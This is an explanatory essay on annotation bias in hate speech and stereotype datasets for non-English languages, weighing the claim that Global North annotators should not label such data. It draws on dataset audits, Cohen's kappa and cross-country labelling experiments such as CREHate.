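# Annotation bias and the labelling of non-English bias datasets by annotators in the Global North

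## How text is labelled, and what the claim about outsourced labelling says

Annotation means labelling text so that a computer model can be trained or tested on it. A label might be "hateful", "offensive" or "stereotype". The annotators who assign the labels may be employees, volunteers, researchers or crowdworkers, who earn a small sum per item. Social media companies use models trained on labelled text to find hate speech, and researchers use labelled text to check whether language models (the programs behind chatbots) repeat prejudices about women, religions or nationalities. A bias dataset is one labelled for hate speech, offensiveness, stereotypes or prejudice.

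Annotation bias is systematic distortion in labels that comes from the labelling process rather than the text. When several people label the same post, their careless mistakes tend to cancel out, but a misunderstanding they all share remains and passes into any model trained on the labels. For languages other than English, this raises the question of who should label a Hindi joke or a Hausa insult, and where that person should live. Some recent research argues that speakers of the language should build bias datasets in their own countries, and that the work should not go to people in the Global North, roughly the richer countries.

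### One post, from collection to test

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for hate speech datasets in 15 African languages, including Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and several neighbouring countries. The writer of a Hausa tweet might call somebody *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south of the country.

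Dataset builders have to collect tweets before anyone can label them, and they rarely sample at random because most posts are harmless. Muhammad and colleagues searched Twitter posts from 2012 to 2023 using keywords, user names, hashtags and locations. Native speakers suggested keywords, influencers asked their followers for more through an anonymous form, and the team added words from existing lexicons of hate speech. The Hausa list had 36 hateful and 149 abusive words. This kind of search can easily miss hatred that uses none of the listed words, and the team acknowledges that some selection bias is unavoidable.

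A pilot round then showed that most of the Hausa tweets were neither hateful nor abusive, because keywords such as *aboki* vary in meaning by region. The team therefore had annotators pick out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a pool, and only these went on to full labelling. This means an annotator has already judged each selected tweet before the formal labelling starts, and that judgement later counts as a vote.

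The annotators labelled each tweet as hate, abusive/offensive or neutral, or marked it as being in the wrong language, in which case the team discarded it. For each hateful tweet they also marked a target: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or "other". The choice of categories can affect how a tweet is labelled. One Hausa tweet in the collection calls its target an idiot and a villager, and it is labelled abusive, with no target group. If the list had included rural origin as a target, the annotators might well have labelled the same tweet as hate.

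The guidelines define the categories and give examples, but researchers have no common definition of hate speech. Muhammad and colleagues mention definitions based on whether the words could endanger a disadvantaged group, whether the writer meant to promote hatred, or whether the words dehumanise a protected group. A contemptuous use of *aboki* might promote hatred without putting anyone in danger, so its label depends partly on which definition the annotators are given.

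The usual crowdwork platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, have no workers for African languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers and put another native speaker in charge of quality for each language. The same three annotators labelled every Hausa tweet, and the majority label became the official one. If one annotator read *aboki* differently from the other two, the final label does not reflect that reading, but the team also published the individual votes.

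The Hausa set holds 6,644 tweets, 343 of them labelled as hate. The team used 4,566 for training, which adjusts a model until its output matches the labels, and kept 1,049 for the final test. The best model trained on Hausa alone scored about 83 out of 100 on a measure that gives each category equal weight. This score measures how closely the model reproduces labels decided by three people's votes. If all three had misread *aboki*, the model would have learned the mistake and the test would have counted it as correct.

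### Where bias gets in

*Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025), a workshop paper on annotation for multilingual language models, classifies annotation bias by origin.

Instruction bias comes from the design of the task's guidelines, examples, label set and interface. A guideline that lists *aboki* as an insult would produce it, and so would the common request to sort text into "positive", "negative" and "neutral", which, as Cui and colleagues point out, leaves no room for irony or mixed feelings. They add that when a language model labels the text, the prompt replaces the guidelines. A model can answer quite differently when asked whether a text is inappropriate than when asked whether it is morally wrong, and the people who write prompts seldom have them reviewed by anyone from the community concerned.

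Annotator bias comes from the labellers' beliefs, knowledge and experience. An annotator from Lagos, in the south, might see an insult in the tweet even with a faultless guideline. Annotators can also miss insults they don't know. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of content moderation in languages with few digital resources, records "shuttlecock" as a slur against Muslim women who wear the burka. An annotator who knows only the badminton term has no reason to flag it.

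The last type, contextual and cultural bias, arises when task design and labelling decisions assume a single worldview, linguistic norm or social setting. Labels such as "polite" or "offensive" may not apply in the same way across languages. This type is harder to separate from the others, because task design also falls under instruction bias and labelling decisions under annotator bias. Cui and colleagues accept that the types overlap, and give an example in which a uniform group of annotators labels dialect text using narrow guidelines, so that all three types of bias skew the result. The category is still useful for identifying a mismatch between the setting a text comes from and the setting its labels come from, which can exist even when the guidelines are clear and the annotators careful.

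New annotators can correct annotator bias but not instruction bias, because a person in Kano who faithfully applies a guideline written in California will reproduce any errors it contains about Kano.

### What agreement between annotators can tell us

Dataset builders usually defend their labels by reporting inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators gave the same answer. The simplest measure is the share of posts that two annotators label the same way. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, warns that this share can overstate reliability, especially when one category is much more common than the rest. If two annotators each label 5 posts in 100 as hateful at random, they will still agree on about 90 of the 100, nearly all of which both labelled harmless.

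Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this kind of luck. Take two annotators, A and B, who label the same 100 posts:

| | B says hate | B says neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says hate | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A says neither | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. To find chance agreement, imagine that each keeps to the same overall rates but chooses without looking. Both would say hate on 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the posts, and both would say neither on 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875. The sum is 0.575. Kappa then compares the agreement achieved beyond chance with the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

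κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.225 / 0.425 ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.53 counts as "moderate" on a verbal scale that many researchers have used since 1977, and journals have typically expected 0.6 or more. James notes that not everyone accepts these thresholds, and the choice of formula also affects the score. The Hausa annotators reached 0.75, and scores across the 15 languages ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, but Muhammad and colleagues used a variant of kappa that treats every category as equally likely. The 100 posts above would score 0.60 with that variant.

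A more serious limit is that kappa measures only consistency. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement because everyone makes the same error. If the guidelines define *aboki* as an insult, three careful annotators could reach a kappa close to 1 and still mislabel every friendly use of the word in tweets from the north.

Agreement within one group also does not predict agreement with another. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) analysed four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who saw the same videos and used the same form. They calculated kappa within each city and a cross-city version, which compares each annotator only with people from the other city. For "sadness", kappa was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and almost as high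 between them, at 0.47. For "contentment", it was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but effectively zero (−0.03) between them.

So annotators within each city mostly agreed on what contentment looks like, but their ideas differed between cities. If the researchers had hired annotators only in Kuala Lumpur, a kappa of 0.64 would have looked reassuring. The result shows that a good kappa from one place cannot rule out differences between countries. It does not show that hate speech labels differ in this way, because the annotators labelled faces rather than sentences, and those in different cities largely agreed on "sadness".

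### Who belongs to the Global North

The terms Global North and Global South group countries by wealth and political position, and correspond only loosely to latitude. Wikipedia's *Global North and Global South* follows the lists of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. By this definition, the South consists of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Europe, the United States and Canada make up most of the North. UNCTAD's *Classification of economies* describes the split between developed and developing economies as a statistical convenience and notes that other organisations draw it somewhat differently.

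The division between Global North and Global South is rough. UNCTAD's *Classification Update* (2025) places Singapore among the developing economies of South-eastern Asia, so a Singaporean annotator counts as Southern even though Singapore is one of the richest places in the world.

In July 2021 UNCTAD moved South Korea from its developing group to its developed one, the first such upgrade since the agency was founded in 1964, according to The Korea Times' *UN agency upgrades Korea to developed economy* (2021). By that classification, Koreans who labelled Korean comments that June were in the Global South, and by August they were in the Global North, though they understood the comments just as well. A literal rule against Northern annotators for non-English text would now keep Koreans from labelling Korean, which presumably nobody wants.

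Another difficulty is that UNCTAD classifies whole economies, not the peoples within them. In New Zealand, a Māori annotator in Auckland and a neighbour who speaks no Māori both count as Northern, but for a dataset of stereotypes about Māori, the difference between them matters more than the category they share. The same problem arises within the United States, where, as Cui and colleagues recount, annotators unfamiliar with African American English have labelled friendly phrases as hateful.

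An annotator may also be an emigrant, such as a Tigrinya speaker who left Ethiopia for Germany at thirty and now labels Tigrinya posts in Berlin. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, recruited annotators who had spent at least half their lives in the region concerned. She would meet that requirement until she turned sixty, because it does not depend on where she lives now. She knows far more than a German colleague, but she may miss a slur that came into use after she left.

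Disagreement between annotators need not follow the line between the Global North and South, even where that line is clear. Both readings of *aboki* are Nigerian. On "contentment", the annotators whom Wong and colleagues hired in Mexico City agreed more with those in Budapest (0.27) than with those in Kuala Lumpur, although Mexico and Malaysia are both in the South. The important distinction seems to be whether an annotator is local, meaning that they live in the community whose language and social relations the text concerns. "Global North" is a crude proxy for not being local.

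### Where the claim comes from

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) states the warning explicitly. Its introduction says that recent studies call for building such datasets locally and advise against "outsourcing bias-related annotation" to the Global North when the language is not English. The concern is that such outsourcing overlooks culturally specific meanings and social dynamics. The paper includes this claim as background to its own project, a quiz-style test of what language models know about Latin American culture, and does not test it.

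For the "recent studies" they cite one paper, *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), on gender bias in Hindi. Hada and colleagues argue that definitions of gender bias vary with culture, and that those from the Global North "should not be used to assess situations and environments in the Global South". One reason is that Hindi has no exact equivalent of the English word "bias", and the usual substitutes mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion. They also call it extremely important to include communities fluent in the language, and they want a varied group of annotators because perceptions of bias depend on background and experience, but they do not warn against outsourcing annotation to the North.

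The warning is a natural extension of Hada and colleagues' position, but it doesn't follow directly from it. Annotators in Bengaluru can apply an American definition of sexism to Hindi sentences, and Hindi speakers in Toronto can apply a definition that women in Lucknow wrote. Hada and colleagues give a reason to object to the first arrangement but much less reason to object to the second, which is the one the warning, taken literally, rules out.

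The word "outsourcing" is also odd here. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes how annotation usually goes the other way, from Northern companies and laboratories to workers in low-income countries. Karmim and colleagues probably mean, more broadly, that Northern institutions decide what counts as bias in other people's languages. That claim is more plausible, and it concerns guidelines at least as much as annotators.

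### The argument as premises

Spelled out, the case for local construction rests on five premises.

1. *Labels vary with the place where annotators live.* The variation has to exceed the ordinary disagreement among neighbours, and it has to appear in the kind of text that bias datasets contain.
2. *Guidelines carry the assumptions of the people who write them.* If so, hiring local annotators to follow imported rules leaves part of the problem in place.
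3. *Existing bias datasets lean on Northern text, rules or annotators.* This is harder to check than it sounds, because text and annotators can come from different places and, according to *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), the creators of English hate speech datasets consistently fail to report either.
4. *This leaning harms the people whom the text concerns.* A wrong label in a research file hurts nobody by itself. The harm needs a route, such as a filter that deletes a friendly post or leaves a slur standing.
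5. *Local construction is feasible and does better than the alternatives.* The alternatives include emigrant annotators, translated datasets, language models and mixed teams. The 15 African datasets suggest that local work can succeed, while the rural women who labelled Hindi sentences for Hada and colleagues agreed little more often than chance.

Even if the first four premises are all true, the recommendation could still fail on the fifth, because local projects might be too expensive or no more accurate than a cheaper method.

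If Kenyans and Canadians label the same posts differently, the difference alone does not show whose labels to use. The argument against outsourced labelling must also assume that a community has the better claim to interpret text about itself. This is hard to dispute for the meaning of *aboki* in Kano, but less obvious for a stereotype about women or a religious minority, because local annotators may share the prejudice. Muhammad and colleagues concede that their annotators' views bring social and cultural biases into the data. "Local" may therefore have to mean the people whom a slur or stereotype targets, a narrower group than the speakers of a language or the residents of a country.

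## Audits of existing datasets: whose text and whose labels

The third premise is that existing bias datasets rely on Northern text, rules or annotators. Several teams have tried to test this by counting how many do. Their counts support the premise much better for text than for annotators, partly because dataset builders rarely record who their annotators were.

### Where the text comes from

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues looked for hate speech datasets in eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They found 143 candidates through an online catalogue, an earlier survey and Google searches. They kept the 75 that were documented, available to them, and focused on hatred of a group rather than general rudeness. Of these, 29 were in English, 12 in Arabic, and 7 each in Spanish and German.

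In 2016 every dataset in this collection was in English, but by 2023 the English share had fallen to 39%. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found no such decline. They suggest that different search methods explain the disagreement, but the results may also be compatible. The 39% figure matches the English share of the whole collection, so it looks cumulative, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the datasets published in each year. If the first datasets were all in English and about 40% of each later year's were too, the cumulative share would keep falling while the English share of new datasets stayed the same.

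A shared language can also hide large differences between countries, so Tonneau and colleagues tried to work out where the people who wrote the posts lived. They used the identification numbers of tweets in 19 English, Arabic and Spanish datasets to request location data from Twitter. If a tweet had coordinates, they took the country from those. Otherwise they ran the location in the user's profile through Google's geocoding service, which converts place names into coordinates. They checked 50 of the resulting matches by hand in each language and found that 92% to 96% were correct. But many users give no location and many old tweets have disappeared, so the team could place only a minority of the English and Spanish posts.

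| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 29 | 12 | 7 |
| Labelled posts | 623,272 | 478,326 | 48,861 |
| Posts with an inferred country | 8% | 52% | 27% |
| Main countries of the authors | US, UK | Jordan | Chile, Spain |
| Datasets where the recorded origins of text and annotators overlap | 0% | 63% | 66% |

These countries' share of the data was far larger than their share of either the language's speakers or its Facebook and Instagram users. Poorer countries were mostly underrepresented: India, Nigeria and Pakistan in English, Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in Arabic, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in Spanish.

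The imbalance has different causes in different languages. In English, the mix of countries closely follows Twitter's own (a correlation of 0.99), and the dataset builders almost never mentioned a country. In Arabic, the correlation is only 0.21 because builders chose particular places. One team collected 403,688 tweets, mostly from users in Jordan's main cities, and these make up 84% of all the Arabic posts. Chile is prominent in Spanish because another team searched for Chilean expressions. A model trained on the whole Arabic collection would learn mostly Jordanian usage and serve Algerians poorly, but this imbalance is between two countries in the Global South.

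Datasets for testing language models on stereotypes and other prejudice are also unevenly spread across languages. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey of these datasets, lists 60 languages other than English. Chinese has 30 datasets, Spanish 28, Arabic 20 and Hindi 16, while 20 languages have one each. Luxembourgish has as many as Kannada, which tens of millions of people in southern India speak. The only language from sub-Saharan Africa on the list is Ganda, from Uganda.

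Many multilingual tests are also translations of English ones. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Of all pairings of a dataset with a language, 56% used text translated from English, 36% used text that people had written in the language itself, and 8% used partly adapted text. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of original text, while Europe and East Asia depended most on translation, so reliance on translation is not specific to the Global South. Only about 25 pairings tested safety or toxicity, so the 56% figure describes multilingual testing in general and is weak evidence about bias datasets.

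An earlier survey, *Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022), gives a much lower figure. Of the 156 datasets it studied, all covering at least one language other than English, 33 involved translation. That survey counted each dataset once, but in the 2026 count an English test translated into thirty languages counts thirty times. The difference therefore doesn't show that translation has become more common.

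### Where the annotators come from

Northern text may be labelled by annotators from elsewhere, and the warning about outsourcing is mainly about annotators. Tonneau and colleagues compared the recorded origins of text and annotators for every English, Arabic and Spanish dataset made from real posts. The two overlapped at least partly in 66% of the Spanish datasets and 63% of the Arabic ones, which seems to mean four out of six and seven out of eleven. The other Spanish and Arabic datasets, and all the English ones, lacked at least one of the two origins, so the comparison found no dataset whose text and annotators were recorded as coming from entirely different places.

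The descriptions of individual datasets show this overlap. Three Tunisians labelled Tunisian posts, three Chileans labelled Chilean tweets, and native speakers of Jordanian Arabic labelled the large Jordanian collection. Eleven Mexicans and one Colombian labelled Mexican tweets for hostility to LGBTQ people. In some of the other languages in the audit, too, Brazilian university students labelled Brazilian tweets and Indonesians labelled Indonesian ones.

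This counts against a broad form of the claim. When builders of Arabic and Spanish hate speech datasets record who labelled the posts, they usually describe people from the places the posts came from. Even if Northern annotators had labelled every dataset with missing information, people from the same places as the posts would still have worked on nearly two thirds of all the datasets. But the numbers are small and cover two languages with many speakers and researchers, so we cannot infer from them who labels datasets in Kannada or Quechua.

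A partial overlap could also hide the arrangement that the warning describes. If Spaniards labelled tweets from both Spain and Mexico, the dataset would count as partly matched, even though Northern annotators had labelled all the Mexican text. The audit describes one reverse case, in which three Latin Americans labelled 4,000 tweets from Spain and Latin America. Either arrangement risks mislabelling. For example, the verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador, so a Spaniard might flag a harmless Ecuadorean tweet, and an Ecuadorean might miss a Spaniard's insult.

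The records also usually omit where annotators live, giving their origin or native language instead. A native speaker of Levantine Arabic may have left Lebanon years ago, so even a well-documented dataset may not show whether its annotators were local.

Builders of English datasets often named only the website where they hired annotators, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or CrowdFlower. One exception is a set of 80,000 English tweets for which 48% of the crowdworkers came from Venezuela. This is the largest departure from local annotation that the audit describes, and it involves workers in the Global South labelling English text, the reverse of the warning about Northern annotators labelling non-English text.

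Yu and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers to judge the sentiment of product reviews in English, Spanish, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. When deciding whether a review was positive or negative, the workers were right 77% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in the other languages, barely better than guessing. Asked to translate a sentence without translation software, a third of them pasted in a machine translation anyway. That share fell to 7% when the team restricted the job to workers who had passed the website's language check. A dataset builder who describes the annotators only as "Mechanical Turk workers" may therefore have labels from people who could not read the text, although the problem in this experiment was language skill rather than location.

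Yu and colleagues also recorded how the builders of the 156 datasets in their survey obtained labels. Crowdworkers supplied labels for 63 datasets, and the builders themselves or other experts did so for 37. For 53 datasets, the builders derived at least some labels automatically, for instance by treating the bullet points above a news article as its summary. Nine papers did not explain where the labels came from. Of the 222 languages in the survey, 68% had no hand-labelled dataset, so for those languages the lack of labels was a more immediate problem than where annotators lived.

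Hand-labelled datasets tended to appear in languages that had their own researchers. Yu and colleagues compared the number of these datasets in each language, excluding English and Chinese, with the number of papers that researchers in the countries matched to that language had submitted to a leading conference in 2020, and found a correlation of 0.71. Matching countries to languages is a crude method, and the correlation cannot show which researchers hired which annotators. Still, the result is more consistent with the Arabic and Spanish records than with the idea that laboratories in the Global North label the data for other regions' languages.

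### Missing records

Wang and colleagues found that the builders of 78 of the 135 hate speech datasets they audited reported nothing about their annotators' backgrounds, so nobody outside those teams can check who labelled the data. Only 18 datasets came with annotators' nationality or other information about their location, while 33 came with their age or gender. Wang and colleagues drew on the same online catalogue as Tonneau and colleagues, so the two audits cover some of the same datasets.

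Auditors can overlook annotators' location. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 papers on hate speech datasets in 20 languages. It checked whether each paper reported the annotators' pay, age, gender, religion, race, education and language skills, but not their country.

The origin of the labelling rules is just as hard to trace. Wang and colleagues found that 71 datasets used an existing definition of hate speech, 41 used one written by their builders, and 23 had no reported definition. Borrowed definitions can bring Northern assumptions into a Southern dataset, but the count does not show where these definitions came from. Rizwan and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers they reviewed compared their definition with the law of a country where people speak the dataset's language.

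To remedy missing records, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman called in 2018 for data statements, short descriptions that accompany a dataset and cover, among other things, who wrote the text and who labelled it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, a longer set of questions about why, how and from whom the builders collected their data. Either format could include an annotator's country. Tonneau and colleagues go further and recommend hiring annotators who share the text's origin, then describing them.

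The audits count some of the information that a completed form would contain, though not the completed forms themselves. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main conferences on language technology and in one journal. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as human readers matched one another.

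For 90% of the tasks, papers reported how they had recruited annotators, and for 86% they reported how many items those annotators had labelled. They gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% of the tasks and reported on annotator training for 19%. Papers in the hand-checked sample mentioned nation of origin so rarely that the team could not reliably measure how well readers agreed about it. Papers on hate speech, bias and similar subjects mentioned language skills slightly more often than others, but their reporting was no better overall. Because the search favoured papers that emphasise their annotation, reporting across the field may be worse.

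In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had been improving since 2018, and it improved more slowly after 2022. The newest multilingual tests are no better documented. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of the 51 benchmarks they examined came with any information about annotators' backgrounds.

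Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a missing record does not prove that a team used the wrong annotators. They also warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details when this is unnecessary or unsafe. If three people label hate speech in a country in the middle of a civil war, publishing each one's religion and home town could put them in danger. Their country of residence and native language would usually be enough to test the claim about the Global North, and would expose them much less.

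### Would other annotators have answered differently?

Even with perfect records, an audit can show only who labelled a dataset, not whether other people would have labelled it the same way. If eleven Mexicans and a Colombian labelled a set of tweets, for example, researchers would have to ask twelve Spanish speakers in Canada to label the same tweets to find out whether their answers differ.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected new labels for 300 items from each of two existing English datasets. Dynahate is a hate speech dataset whose trained annotators were mostly British. Social Chemistry is a collection of everyday actions that mostly American annotators had judged as acceptable or unacceptable. The team put the items on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In return for their answers, volunteers saw how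 they compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. The study collected 16,299 answers from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries.

The team grouped volunteers by the country where they had lived longest, averaged each group's answers to each item, and correlated the averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's average rose and fell exactly in step with the labels, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

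| Country group | Hate speech answers | Correlation with hate speech labels | Correlation with acceptability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Confucian (East Asia) | 154 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| African-Islamic | 234 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Baltic | 54 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
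| West and South Asia | 116 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that both datasets align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The hate speech results by country suggest a narrower alignment with English-speaking countries, which score well above every other group. Catholic Europe, which is in the Global North, scores lowest. The acceptability results look a little more like a North–South divide, with Latin America and the African-Islamic countries scoring lowest, but the East Asian group is within 0.01 of the English-speaking group.

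The size of the groups also affects the scores. The English-speaking volunteers gave about 13 answers per hate speech item, so their individual quirks largely averaged out. The African-Islamic group gave fewer than one per item, so its "average" was often a single person's opinion. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If one answer has reliability ρ, the average of k answers has reliability

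kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Agreement among the English-speaking volunteers was 0.40 on a scale similar to kappa. If that is taken as the reliability of one volunteer's answer, the reliability of their average is about 0.90. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so with one English-speaking volunteer per item the correlation would have been about 0.70 × √(0.40 / 0.90) ≈ 0.47, the same as the East Asian group's score.

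Group size alone could explain much of the gap in the table, though probably not all of it. Volunteers in their fifties gave only 199 hate speech answers and still reached 0.57, while non-native English speakers gave 1,020 answers and reached only 0.46. Native speakers reached 0.70. The difference between native and non-native speakers therefore looks real, but it may have as much to do with catching the tone of an English sentence as with different ideas about hatred.

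Volunteers are also an unusual sample. They need internet access, enough English to follow the task and some curiosity about how they compare with other people, so a volunteer from Cairo may resemble the original annotators more than most Egyptians do. That would make the differences between countries look smaller than they are. In the smallest groups, chance can outweigh every other influence on the results. The highest hate speech correlation for any group of countries, 0.77, came from people currently living in West and South Asia, who gave a total of 21 answers.

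Santy and colleagues had people around the world relabel English text, whereas the warning is about annotators in the Global North labelling text in other languages. If an Egyptian misjudges a British insult, it is plausible that a Briton would misjudge an Egyptian one, but the study did not test that.

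## Experiments in which several countries label the same text

Researchers can test whether labels depend on where annotators live by giving people in several countries the same posts and instructions. Santy and colleagues did this with volunteers, but few of them lived outside the English-speaking countries. Three other experiments recruited paid annotators by country or region to label hate speech, offensive comments and stereotypes. All three found differences between places, but these differences are smaller than the headline figures suggest and seldom divide the Global North from the Global South.

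### Five English-speaking countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts, each labelled by people in Australia, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Africa. The researchers took 980 posts from SBIC, an existing dataset that mostly reflects North American views, and collected 150 more from each of the four countries other than the US. To find these, they asked residents which groups people in their country often attack and with what words, then searched local Reddit forums and the comments on local news channels' YouTube videos.

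Two residents gave each candidate post a preliminary label, and the team kept equal numbers of posts with zero, one and two votes for hate. The residents had therefore disagreed about a third of the posts the team kept, so the final labels probably show more disagreement than labels for a random sample of posts would.

The 1,061 annotators had to be citizens and residents of their country and to have spent most of their lives there. They read the United Nations definition of hate speech and some examples, then each labelled 15 posts as "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". Each post received five usable labels from each country, and the majority became that country's label.

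All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts, and one country differed from the other four on another 25.5%. A single vote on one panel can break unanimity, so it is easier to compare two countries at a time. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts on average. Australia and the UK agreed most often, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, at 74.0%.

Two groups of five people will disagree about some posts even if everyone comes from the same country. To estimate how much of the disagreement between countries was of this kind, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality, drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, and compared the groups' majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times. The mixed groups agreed on about 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across draws.

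| Groups compared | Agreement | Distance from the average for mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and UK | 83.7% | 3.22 standard deviations above |
| US and UK | about 82% | 1.77 above |
| Randomly mixed groups | about 81% | – |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% | about 2.6 below |
| UK and Singapore | about 77% | 5.01 below |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% | 8.44 below |

Gaps this size are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest in practice. On average, pairs of countries agreed on only about two fewer posts per hundred than the mixed groups did. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of the posts, but the mixed groups disagreed on 19%, so only about seven percentage points need a separate explanation.

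Lee and colleagues attribute the gaps to culture. They compared agreement with an index of cultural distance, which estimates how far two countries' norms differ, and found that culturally distant countries tended to agree less (correlation −0.658). But the correlation is based on only ten pairs of countries, and each country appears in four of them, so one unusual panel would affect four of the ten data points. The reported significance (p = 0.039) therefore probably overstates the evidence.

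The Singaporean panel may well have been unusual. The team recruited annotators through Prolific in Australia, the UK and South Africa, through Amazon Mechanical Turk in the US, and through Tictag in Singapore. The panels also differed in age and religion. Of the South Africans, 73% were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. About three quarters of the South Africans were Christian, while most of the Australians and Britons had no religion. Any of these differences could be mistaken for a difference between countries.

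Agreement within the panels also varied. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.46 for the Americans and 0.43 for the British, but only 0.35 for the South Africans and 0.34 for the Singaporeans. When a panel is divided, one vote can easily change its majority label, which lowers its agreement with every other panel. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, compared the same annotators as individuals and found that two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Singaporeans share a view of hate speech that outsiders fail to understand.

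The results also only partly follow the North-South divide. Singapore and South Africa are both in the Global South under UNCTAD's classification, yet each agreed more with every Northern country than with the other. The three Northern countries tended to agree with one another, but they are also the three where English is the main language and whose histories are most closely connected.

### Posts that need local knowledge

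The case for local annotators is strongest for posts that refer to local groups and events, and the panels disagreed more about these. Average agreement between two countries was 80.5% on the SBIC posts and 76.2% on the newly collected ones. It was lowest for Australian posts (72.9%), followed by British (74.9%), Singaporean (78.3%) and South African ones (78.5%). These averages cover all ten pairs of countries, so they do not show whether annotators from a post's own country labelled it differently from the rest.

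Local knowledge can help annotators recognise insults that some outsiders miss. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled an Australian post containing a slur for Aboriginal people as hate, but the American and Singaporean panels did not. Every panel except the Australian one labelled a British post containing "pikey", a slur for Travellers, as hate.

Another post complains that Malays in Singapore have a sickening "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British panels labelled this as hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. The Singaporeans may have correctly recognised an ordinary grumble, or they may have excused a prejudice against a minority in their own country. The team recorded all the Singaporean annotators as Asian, so the data cannot show whether Malay annotators judged the post differently from Chinese or Indian ones.

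To see why the panels disagreed, two members of the team read 400 of the 692 posts on which the countries' labels differed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as annotators' own views on divisive topics. They attributed the rest to missing information and careless labelling. Posts that needed more context were more common among the newly collected ones. These explanations are the readers' guesses, since nobody asked the annotators, but they suggest that ignorance of local facts was not the main problem. Disagreements over sarcasm are harder to classify, because a reader may need local knowledge to recognise it.

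Lee and colleagues also asked language models to label the posts. GPT-4, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Disagreement among each country's annotators does not fully explain the gap, because on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels but 87% of the Singaporean ones. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4 matched slightly fewer of the Singaporean labels, 73.3%. GPT-3.5, an older model, instead matched Singaporean labels slightly more often than American ones.

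### Twenty-one countries

A much larger experiment used a single recruitment platform for every country, which removes one of CREHate's weaknesses. In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments for offensiveness. The countries fall into eight regions, with two to four in each, and every participant reported a high level of English.

The 4,554 comments came from two collections published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The team chose half of them because the original annotators had disagreed about them, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed a moral sentiment. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, found that people agree more about comments at either end of a hate scale than about those in the middle. D3CODE therefore probably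 shows more disagreement than ordinary comments would.

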